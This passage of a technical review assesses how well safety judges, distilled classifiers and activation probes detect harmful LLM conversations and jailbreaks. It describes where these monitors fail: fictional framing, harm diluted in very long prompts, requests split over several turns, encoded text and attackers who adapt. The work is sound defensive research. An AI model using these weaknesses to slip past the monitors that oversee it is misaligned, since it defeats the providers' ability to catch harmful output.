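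Judges may be more accurate on typical responses than these results suggest, because the team saved effort by having people label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. StrongREJECT would call them all harmful, so it would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was on responses in general. Any judge that tends to make the same mistakes will also score near 50%. The audit does show that judges are bad at catching one another's false alarms. It is much less informative about misses, because it left out every harmful response that StrongREJECT had failed to flag.

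*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) got far better results without that filter. It compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and HarmBench's judge scored 88.3% on the first. The second set contained no outright refusals, so easy cases of that kind cannot explain the high scores. Accuracy on that set still overstates how well the judges did, because only 73 of its 330 responses were harmful and a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 78%. One judge with 85.5% accuracy was right in only 64.7% of its flags.

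Five of Mu's six judges used the same 27-billion-parameter model, so the differences among those five came from how they prompted it. The best, JADES, split a harmful request into sub-questions and scored the response on each. Judges that asked for a single overall verdict did worse. This supports the approach behind the Iris probe, whose judge also used a series of narrower questions, but no one has reported how well that judge matches human labels under attack.

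### Correcting attack success rates

False alarms inflate reported attack success, especially for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response, so each attempt is another chance for a false alarm to count as a success. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

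Precision alone is the right correction only for a judge that misses almost nothing. The full relation is

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms, and dividing by its recall restores the harmful responses it missed. For HarmBench's judge in Gao's audit, 53% × 0.835 ÷ 0.974 gives the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying by precision alone would move the reported 8% further from the truth, because that judge's main error is missing harm. Gao makes this point about all three chat models. The formula assumes that precision and recall are the same on the new attacks as on the labelled sample, which the audits give good reason to doubt.

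### Recorded responses and live filters

In all of these audits, the judge reads a recorded, finished response and decides whether an attack worked. A live filter may have to decide before there is any response, and an attacker it blocks can try again. The attacks in *Know Thy Judge* come closer to live conditions, but they require the attacker to make the target model add the necessary text to its own response. Eiras and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for some models but did not demonstrate it.

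The false positive rates are even harder to carry over to ordinary traffic, because the harmless examples in these audits are mostly refusals and failed attempts to answer harmful requests, which are rare there. WildGuard's 12% false positive rate in *Know Thy Judge* would be too high for a live filter, but its rate on everyday conversations could be far lower.

Some errors also matter more when measuring attack success than when filtering live responses. In *AnchorRep*, WildGuard flagged 71% of garbled responses as unsafe. That would badly distort a measurement of attack success, since some attacks produce a lot of garbled text, but a live filter that blocked gibberish would inconvenience few people. Missing a harmful response is a serious error in both roles.

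### Which errors a student copies

None of the audits trained a student on the judges they tested, so estimates of how much of a judge's weakness a student inherits have to rely on theory and other experiments. The main distinction is between random errors, which are unrelated to the content of a case, and systematic errors, which recur on cases of a particular kind.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 harmful conversations and wrongly marks 100 as harmless. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels in any group of similar conversations will still be correct. A student that learns the most common label in each group will flag all 1,000 and outperform its judge. If the judge instead mislabels exactly the 100 conversations framed as fiction, the student will learn that fiction is harmless. The judge is 90% accurate in both cases, but in the second an attacker can get past the student every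 time by using a fictional framing.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how often the judge errs on each kind of case. If a judge misses a share m of the harmful cases of some kind, and nothing the student can detect separates the missed cases from the rest, cross-entropy training pushes the student's score for all of them towards 1 − m. In *Know Thy Judge*, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of harmful stories and ShieldGemma missed 70%. Under this assumption, a student of HarmBench's judge would score harmful stories at about 0.64 and, with a threshold of 0.5, flag them all. A student of ShieldGemma would score them at about 0.30 and flag none. Learning this average score can also make the judge's weakness worse. If the provider set the threshold at 0.7 to limit false alarms, the student of HarmBench's judge would miss every harmful story, even though the judge caught 64% of them.

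Classifiers can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and test accuracy stayed above 90%. The correct label was still slightly more common than any other, at about 10.9% against 9.9% for each wrong digit. Learning from such labels takes more data, but a judge can supply that cheaply. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved that with enough data certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if random errors affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes, which gives a limit of 50% for a harmful-or-harmless decision.

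Judges' errors appear systematic. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with artificial noise and found that the model's mistakes reflected the relationships between classes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge mistook many refusals for compliance but few compliant responses for refusals. Different judges also share errors. When Schwinn and colleagues selected responses that all but one of their judges had misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Averaging several judges' scores did not make them agree with human ratings. A provider that trained a student classifier on the judges' majority vote would therefore still pass on many of their errors.

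Even the strongest judges make systematic errors when a safety policy differs from the usual ones. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT and Claude models, such policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. When the team presented the same rules as a choice between categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many. So they could apply the new rules, but tended to fall back on the idea of safety they had learned in training. This weakens an advantage of judges that read a written policy, because a provider that edits the policy and has the judge relabel its data may train the new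 student partly on the old rules.

Distillation may pass on systematic errors more readily than correct knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that an imperfect teacher's errors transfer disproportionately, because the loss rewards the student for assigning probability to the teacher's wrong answers. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify a bias that its teacher has only partly unlearned. The Iris probe suggested that students do not copy every mistake. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) likewise distinguishes noise in the teacher's labels, which a student can smooth out, from bias, which it picks up through imitation.

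Correct human labels can offset some of this, because the mixed loss described earlier averages them with the judge's scores. *PCoreSet* (2025) also derives this result. If a judge wrongly gives a harmful case a score of 0.1, a correct human label with half the weight raises the target to 0.55, which flags the case at a threshold of 0.5. With 40% of the weight on the label, the target is 0.46 and the student learns to miss the case. If the judge also supplied the label, the target is at most 0.1 whatever the weights.

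## Small classifiers compared with judges on held-out tests

Small classifiers often match large judges on held-out tests, which use examples kept out of training, and some beat the judge they were trained to imitate. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The classifiers do best on test data that resemble their training data and compare less well with judges on other data. The attacks in these tests also weren't designed to evade the classifiers.

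### Average scores on public benchmarks

*HarmAug* (2024) uses old models but is a clear case of a student beating its teacher on average. The teacher was Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter judge. Lee and colleagues worried that a small student would overfit because existing datasets contain too few kinds of harmful request. They had another language model write 100,000 new harmful requests, paired each with a refusal, a harmful answer and an empty answer, and used Llama Guard 3 to label every pair. A clustering program sorted the requests in the original dataset into 65 groups and those in the enlarged dataset into 332.

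The table gives F1 scores on four public benchmarks. It includes WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter judge that had no part in training the student.

| Benchmark | Student (435 million) | Teacher, Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.727 |
| ToxicChat | 0.628 | 0.486 | 0.655 |
| HarmBench | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.758 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
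| Average | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.748 |

The student trails its teacher on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench and leads on WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. However, its training data included another part of WildGuardMix. Without that benchmark, the student's average lead shrinks from 0.028 to 0.013, and the rest comes entirely from ToxicChat, where the teacher does badly. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this pattern, which also holds by AUPRC, a measure that covers all thresholds. By AUPRC, the student is far ahead on ToxicChat (0.755 against 0.482) and slightly behind on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench.

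The student can beat its teacher, Llama Guard 3, because it had a second source of labels. Half the weight in its loss went to the labels that came with the data, and for WildGuardMix these did not come from Llama Guard 3. WildGuard was also trained on WildGuardMix, so it is a fairer comparison, and it beats the student on every benchmark except WildGuardMix. The data therefore probably account for much of the student's advantage over Llama Guard 3. A student trained without the 100,000 synthetic requests still had a higher average F1 (0.727) than the teacher. Adding those requests raised average F1 by less than 0.01 and average AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.836.

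### Searching for the student's mistakes

Lee and colleagues also trained a language model to write prompts, rewarding it when the student gave high harm scores to a target model's responses and when the prompts stayed close to natural language. The trained model then wrote 1,024 prompts, the target model responded to each one five times, and Llama Guard 3 rescored the responses.

A search like this tends to find a classifier's errors, because a harmless response that fools the classifier earns the same reward as a harmful one. The teacher's score of 0.82 was almost the same as the student's 0.83, which suggests that the student did not have many such errors. When two older classifiers, RoBERTa-R4 and HateBERT, were used in place of the student, the reward during training reached 0.84, but the teacher's score was 0.00 because the search had found only prompts that fooled those classifiers.

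This result concerns false alarms, because the search looked for inputs with high scores. Someone trying to evade the classifier needs harmful content with a low score, so a student could pass this test perfectly and still miss a lot of harmful content. The older classifiers were also weak comparisons, since they were already failing on ordinary test data, with F1 scores of 0.03 and 0.14 on HarmBench. The experiment does support Lee and colleagues' intended use, which was to replace the teacher with the student when searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. Doing so cut the search from over 17 hours to about 9 and produced more varied prompts.

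Another of their experiments did test misses, using CipherChat, a static attack set of 25 pairs of harmful requests and responses written in a numerical code. Neither the student nor Llama Guard 3 detected them reliably, with both models' AUPRC below 0.5. The team then trained both models further on a mixture of CipherChat and WildGuardMix. After 200 steps, the student's AUPRC was above 0.9 on CipherChat and remained above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly, and its training took about twice as long.

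The student may have inherited the shared failure from its teacher, since a teacher that cannot read a code cannot label it correctly. But the student might have missed encoded text even with a perfect teacher, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show a practical advantage of small classifiers, which can be quick and cheap to repair once a provider has labelled examples of an attack. The repair depended on training with the same code that appeared in the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would work on other codes.

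### Distilling robustness deliberately

Lee and colleagues repaired their student after finding a weakness, whereas Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, tried to train robustness into a teacher and pass it on. Their *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, or ADRAG, looks up similar requests with known labels and gives them to the classifier along with the new request. This helps when a request is ambiguous. For example, asking a music app for songs like one with a violent title may look like a request for harmful content unless the classifier has context showing that the phrase is a song title.

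Retrieval also creates a new way to fail, because a misleading example can lead to a wrong verdict. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the teacher on both clean and corrupted inputs. Some of the corrupted inputs placed false, ambiguous or only loosely related examples beside the request, and others had altered characters or reordered words. They first trained the teacher alone, then trained the teacher and student together, and finally trained the student from a frozen teacher.

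The 149-million-parameter student scored below its 395-million-parameter teacher on all ten benchmarks. On the two that shared sources with the training data, its F1 was 0.002 and 0.004 lower. On the other eight, it was 0.007 to 0.018 lower, averaging 0.012. These differences are small, but the average loss was about four times as large on unfamiliar data. The loss was also larger on unfamiliar data in the experiments on compressed versions of BERT.

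In a separate comparison, the team trained every model only on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and averaged F1 over six benchmarks. An ordinary classifier of the teacher's size scored 0.557. Adding retrieval raised this to 0.563, and adding the corrupted inputs raised it to 0.600. The smaller student kept most of that gain, scoring 0.592, but on WildJailbreak the student scored 0.939, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 0.946. The method helped mainly on toxicity benchmarks.

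ADRAG only partly tests whether distillation can preserve a judge's robustness. Its teacher is a text encoder less than three times the size of the student, so the compression is mild. Its corrupted inputs mostly imitate noise, such as typing errors and poor search results, whereas an attacker would search for changes that fool the classifier. In Goldblum and colleagues' image experiments, robust distillation worked by finding the worst alteration for the student at each training step. By contrast, ADRAG's distillation loss, as Guo and colleagues write it, matches the student to the teacher on clean inputs. Corrupted inputs appear only in the teacher's loss, so the student isn't directly trained to match its teacher on altered requests.

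ADRAG's reported lead over GPT-4 is also fragile, because it depends on one benchmark, JailJudge. The student's mean F1 on the eight unfamiliar benchmarks is 0.849 and GPT-4's is 0.806, but GPT-4 scored only 0.211 on JailJudge. Without JailJudge, GPT-4 is ahead by 0.890 to 0.880. The student does have a clear advantage in speed. Nine out of ten of its classifications took at most 2.83 milliseconds, against 46.70 for WildGuard, and looking up the examples added about 2 milliseconds.

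The retrieval design also lets operators add newly labelled requests to the collection without retraining the classifier, a benefit that F1 scores don't measure. This could make policy changes after training less of a problem, but the collection has to stay accurate. On Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, 71% of the retrieved examples were misleading, and retrieval without training on corrupted inputs lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471.

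### Learning from the vote of seven judges

A provider can also try to improve a student's labels by taking the majority verdict of several judges. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), at PricewaterhouseCoopers, did this in *Do Encoders Suffice?* They ran nearly 10,000 requests through 16 language models with several attack techniques, which produced about 563,000 responses. Seven judges then voted on whether each response was harmful. Two were versions of Llama Guard, and the other five were prompted models, including two sizes of Claude.

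The judges disagreed widely. Jeon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the judges' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.232 across the full dataset. If the judges had flagged half of all responses, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that two randomly chosen judges agreed on about 62% of responses. For requests split into innocent-looking parts over several turns, kappa fell to 0.095, or about 55% agreement under the same assumption. These votes therefore give a student classifier very little to learn from on split requests, which are the cases that most need a careful judge.

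The disagreement was also systematic. StrongREJECT scores how far a response complies with the request, while Llama Guard sorts content into categories of harm. StrongREJECT's agreement with the two Llama Guard versions was barely above chance (0.10 and 0.12). Two of the prompted judges, which used different models, agreed with each other much better, at 0.67. Majority voting removes random errors, but here it partly decides between two definitions of harm, so the result depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel.

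To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues made a second training set from only the responses that every judge labelled safe or at least five labelled harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805, though some rise was inevitable because the filter selected for agreement among the judges. As with the unlabelled chunks in the Iris data, the student is then trained on fewer borderline cases, and split requests are probably overrepresented among those removed.

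The test used 42,899 responses to requests from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks not used in training. The encoder with 150 million parameters missed 42.2% of the harmful cases, and the one with 400 million missed 14.6%. At face value, the smaller encoder seems to lack the capacity for the task.

That conclusion is unreliable because the test labels describe the request, not the response. If a model refuses a request for weapon instructions, the judges would label the response safe, and so should a student trained on their votes. The test would count that as a miss because the request was harmful. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and complies with the other 40. A perfect classifier of responses would flag only those 40 and have a miss rate of 60%, while one that flagged every mention of a dangerous subject, including in refusals, would have a miss rate of zero.

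The larger encoder may therefore be better at finding harm, or it may rely more on the subject of the conversation. Telling these apart would require labels for the responses themselves, which the team did not add. The paper describes its labels as ground truth, but they measure something different from what the encoders had learned to predict.

One strength of the design is that Jeon and colleagues kept all responses to the same question in the same split. Each question appears many times in the data, once for every model and technique, so a random split would have let the encoders see test questions during training. But the final test overlaps with the training data in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models that wrote the test responses, had also written training responses, and both sets used the same four attack techniques. An attacking model planned each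 multi-turn conversation in advance, without seeing how the target or the encoder reacted. The miss rates therefore apply to new questions asked through familiar forms of attack.

### Reusing the guarded model's activations

Probes use the internal representations of a much larger model, whereas text encoders have to interpret a conversation with their own limited capacity. Probes could therefore in principle recognise unfamiliar attacks better than their size suggests. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in their work on representation re-use by comparing probes with separate language models of several sizes on requests about biological weapons.

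Each classifier trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions rewritten in various formats, some of which did not appear in training. The other 2,500 came from hired attackers who had gotten harmful responses from Claude models guarded by other classifiers.

The details of a probe mattered a lot. The simplest version averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest separate model, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the largest. A short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. A better version scored each token and updated a running average:

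new average = ½ × current token's score + ½ × previous average

The probe's final score was the highest value that this running average reached. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.01, but the running average peaks at 0.999. This probe added almost no computation. It performed better than a separate model that used 2% as much computation as the largest model, and worse than one that used 9%. Another probe did about as well by appending a question about whether the prompt was harmful and reading the activations at the end, but it required more computation.

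The best low-compute method retrained only a copy of the guarded model's last layer for classification. It performed about as well as a separate model that used 25% as much compute as the largest. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The guarded model's activations apparently already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

These partly retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that performed equally well on the test. The validation data came from the same kind of synthetic prompts as the training data, while the test included unfamiliar attacks. A provider that chose its classifier by validation loss would have rejected one that generalised well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained classifiers generalise better because their underlying model is larger. If so, a probe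 on a capable model may lose less robustness than a separate classifier that uses similar compute.

The study did not test the probes against attackers who target them. The hired attackers had never encountered these classifiers, and they attacked Claude 3.5 models, whereas the probes ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model the attacker is manipulating. An input that changes how the model interprets a request may also change what the probe receives.

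Google has also developed probes for its Gemini models, and OpenAI uses them at scale within the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, before a model that reviews cases and an agent that investigates them. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers described how the company trains such classifiers. Alfano and colleagues summarise the design as a small neural network applied to each token, followed by an attention step that weighs the tokens against each other. The classifier's labels apply to whole turns of a conversation.

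Alfano and colleagues tested a probe with an attention step similar to OpenAI's on the Iris data. It caught 88.4% of harmful chunks but flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, a worse trade-off than the Iris probe's. Their version was trained on chunks and differed from OpenAI's in other details, so the result is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's classifiers work.

### The Iris probe and its teacher

The Iris experiments come closest of these studies to the situation that concerns a provider, because they trained a tiny student model on the verdicts of an expensive, deliberate judge. The probe outscored Kimi K3 (93.1% against 72.7%), but this comparison cannot show that the probe matches that judge.

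Kimi K3 was not the teacher, and the test used the teacher's verdicts as the correct answers. The teacher would therefore score 100% with no false alarms, and a student could at best tie it. The 93.1% is the share of the harm identified by the teacher that the probe also found. Alfano and colleagues say that a probe can beat a single-call classifier without surpassing the workflow that produced its labels.

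The probe disagrees with its judge on the remaining 6.9% of harmful cases, which is the quantity ε in the earlier bound. If an attacker could make each of these cases ten times as common, up to 69% of attempts would get past the probe even though the judge would have caught them. Testing whether the probe is as accurate as the judge would require scoring both against careful human labels for a sample of chunks, including chunks the judge left unlabelled.

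The apparent size of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 also depends on the metric. The table uses thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| Share flagged | Iris probe | Kimi K3, one call per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful user requests | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Harmful help from the model | 92.4% | 67.5% |
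| Conversations containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's lead over Kimi K3 shrinks from 20 points on individual steps to 1.5 on whole conversations. Kimi K3 usually detects that a conversation contains harm but misses many of the individual harmful steps, especially the monitored model's replies. At this setting, the two monitors are nearly equivalent for a provider that reviews conversations afterwards, but the probe is better for interrupting a response, which requires locating the harm. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe also leads on whole conversations, by 80.2% to 64.9%.

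The probe's ability to locate harm came from the detail in its labels. In a matched experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for the whole conversation. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 on harmful requests and 0.863 on harmful help, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. The conversation-label probe was slightly better at detecting conversations containing harm (0.958 against 0.947). If a judge gives only one verdict per conversation, a classifier distilled from it may learn to recognise harmful conversations without learning which parts are harmful.

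A probe also has to detect harm early enough to be useful. Of 2,828 conversations containing harm, the probe raised its first alarm during the first harmful chunk in 1,586. In 279, it raised the alarm earlier, in a chunk that the judge had called harmless or left unlabelled. In 795, it raised the alarm only after the first harmful chunk, and in 168 it never did. So although the probe flagged 94.1% of these conversations overall, in about a third of them it had raised no alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk.

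The false alarms were just as unevenly distributed. The probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. Some of the flags in the partly harmful conversations were probably the judge's mistakes, as the manual review suggested. Others may have occurred because the student's scores rise and then stay high for a while. The 0.8% figure is more relevant to ordinary users.

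Size does not seem to limit this student. Probes that took far more computation to run scored about the same, at 0.871 to 0.878 on the measure above, compared with 0.884 for the Iris probe. A simpler probe with no memory of earlier tokens scored 0.835. The probes with and without memory performed about equally with 10,000 labelled chunks, and the gap opened as the data grew. Detection was still improving at roughly a million chunks. Of the four sources of loss, a lack of capacity seems to matter less here than the supply of labels, which a provider can increase by running the judge for longer.

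### The Iris probe on other data

The probe's scores differ widely between sources of conversations, which its overall score doesn't show. In the table, the synthetic campaign comes from the automated attacker, and Gray Swan and Handshake are the outside vendors.

| Source | Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting |
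|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% | 92.1% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% | 72.7% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% | 77.0% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% | 93.2% |

At the strict setting, the probe missed 7.9% of harmful synthetic conversations and 27.3% of harmful deployment conversations. Unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason, because deployment data made up over half of the training set. Real conversations are harder to classify, at least for this probe. A provider that tested only on conversations from its own automated attacker would greatly overestimate how much harm the probe catches and greatly underestimate how often it interrupts harmless users. The Gray Swan figure of 19.3% is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the difference between synthetic and deployment data is far larger than chance would explain.

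Within the synthetic campaign, the probe generalized better to a change of setting. In some conversations a language model invented the results of the agent's commands, and in others the commands ran on real isolated machines. Training on the invented environments largely carried over to the real ones. Detection weakened in long conversations for both the probe and the language-model judges, but the probe performed better than the judges at every length. Only 29 conversations had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk under test, so the figures for very long conversations are rough.

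Alfano and colleagues tested 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's public set of cybersecurity requests, and left all thresholds unchanged. This test is more independent because the labels did not come from the probe's teacher and each case is a single short request, unlike the long agent sessions in the training data. The table compares these results with those on harmful user requests in the Iris test set, at the 5% setting.

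| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, Iris test set | Harmful requests caught, CyberSecEval | Harmless requests flagged, CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 94.7% | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.4% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 74.8% | 2.3% |

Every monitor did worse on CyberSecEval, but the probe lost 16 points, compared with 4 to 9 for the three large models. The probe's lead over the large models shrank from at least 10 points to between 2 and 4, and it flagged more harmless requests than any of them. The difference in false alarms was larger at the stricter setting, where the probe flagged 2.0% of harmless requests and none of the large models flagged more than 0.3%.

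Across all false positive rates below 10%, the three large models scored between 0.877 and 0.893, and the probe scored 0.867. The gap between the probe and Kimi K3 is within statistical error, but the probe no longer had the clear lead it held on its own test set. Part of that lead probably came from learning this particular judge's labeling patterns, and part from training on long sessions, neither of which helps here. The experiment changed the labels and the type of input at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

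The Iris probe also lost its advantage over the attention probe on CyberSecEval, where it scored slightly lower (0.867 against 0.873), although the attention probe had the lowest score of any probe on the Iris test set. A running memory of earlier tokens helps little when a conversation consists of one short request. A provider that chooses a probe design based on one kind of traffic may therefore gain nothing from that choice on another.

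The last test used deliberate attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had tried to get harmful help from the Beam model on 88 tasks, revising its attempts based on Beam's responses, and succeeded in 8.27% of attempts. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful conversations with the probe running and counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. This lowered the success rate to 0.56% of all attempts. Most flags came before Beam began its answer.

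The probe looks less effective when results are counted by task rather than by attempt. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 tasks. With the probe, at least one success remained unflagged on 16 of the 88 tasks (18%). The per-task rate matters more than the average across attempts when an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying.

Both figures also come from attacks that Shade adapted to Beam alone. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so it wasn't selecting for attacks that the probe misses. In a live system, an attacker would see which attempts were blocked and could concentrate on the approaches that got through. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the probe's training conversations, so the probe may have been trained on attacks similar to Shade's. The 0.56% could therefore mislead in the same way as defensive distillation's 0.45%.

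## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

The CyberSecEval test of the Iris probe changed both the labels and the inputs. Other experiments keep a classifier fixed and change one thing at a time, such as the length, wording or spelling of its inputs, or the policy that applies to them. Some classifiers that caught nearly everything in ordinary tests caught almost nothing after such a change. Their small size explains only part of this, and some much larger judges also failed.

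### Long prompts, many turns and new attacks

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes mostly on short prompts. The training data contained 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no long prompts. They then tested the probes on nine kinds of input.

Five types of input were harmful: short attack requests, similar requests inside very long prompts full of code, conversations that begin innocently and escalate, short attack requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, and "red-team" prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden an attack request in a story. Four types were harmless: ordinary coding prompts, very long coding prompts (over 900,000 tokens on average), short security questions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations about security that never become malicious.

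The table compares three probes with two Gemini models prompted to act as judges. The mean linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, while the attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. The "selected" probe is the one Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments.

| Test inputs | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
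|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful, share missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| Red-team prompts | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless, share flagged** | | | | | |
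| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% |

The study used a judge only to confirm that responses to the red-team prompts were harmful. Most of its labels did not come from a judge, so it does not measure losses from distillation itself.

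The long attacks caused the largest failure. As in the representation re-use study, averaging dilutes a short harmful passage, even if an attention probe gives that passage extra weight. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens that each score +1, every other token scores −1, and the probe gives each harmful token 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. The probe flags any prompt with a weighted average above zero. In a 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens have a total weight of 1,000 and the other 80 tokens have a total weight of 80, so the average is (1,000 − 80) ÷ 1,080, or about 0.85, and the probe flags the prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, the total weight of the other tokens rises to 899,980, so the average falls to about −0.998 and the probe misses the attack.

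The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, at least one window lies entirely within the harmful passage and scores +1, however long the document is. This change cut the share of long attacks that the probe missed to 3.0%, without training on any long prompts.

Taking a maximum also creates more chances for false alarms. If each harmless window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Some of the other designs had this problem. A linear probe that used the maximum of a running average of its scores missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. A probe that took maximums over single tokens flagged 82.1%. Averaging over 10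 tokens first probably helps because one odd token can no longer trigger an alarm.

Short windows help less when the harmful intent is spread over a conversation or hidden in a story. The selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and red-team prompts as Flash. Part of the multi-turn difference may come from the classifiers' thresholds, because Flash also flagged more of the harmless multi-turn conversations. The flag rates on harmless conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests that only 61 were tested, so this comparison is rough. For the red-team prompts, no matching set of harmless stories exists, so it isn't clear how many false alarms would come with Flash's better detection.

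The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, perhaps because the text added to them looks unusual rather than because the probe recognizes harmful requests better. The team made these prompts by altering the short attacks in the test set. Flash missed 8.6% of the originals and 8.7% of the altered versions, while the selected probe's miss rate fell from 8.6% to 2.4%. If the probe was detecting the unusual text, it might also flag harmless requests altered in the same way, which the study did not test. It also would not have this signal when a jailbreak is written as a fluent story.

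Gemini wrote each prompt in the red-team set in one attempt, without feedback from the probe, so the 42.5% miss rate is for a static attack set, although Kramár and colleagues call it adaptive. They had also tried revising prompts repeatedly, but this did not work significantly better.

### Newly written prompts

Dedicated judges, like probes, can fail on unfamiliar wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public judges with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a company's security review. Every model that Young compared was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, had the largest drop, from 91.0% to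 33.8%.

Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

Young's totals make it possible to estimate detection separately. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767, and classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those 49 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The table applies the same calculation to other models. (Young's breakdown by source lists 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total, but the stated total matches the published accuracy figures.)

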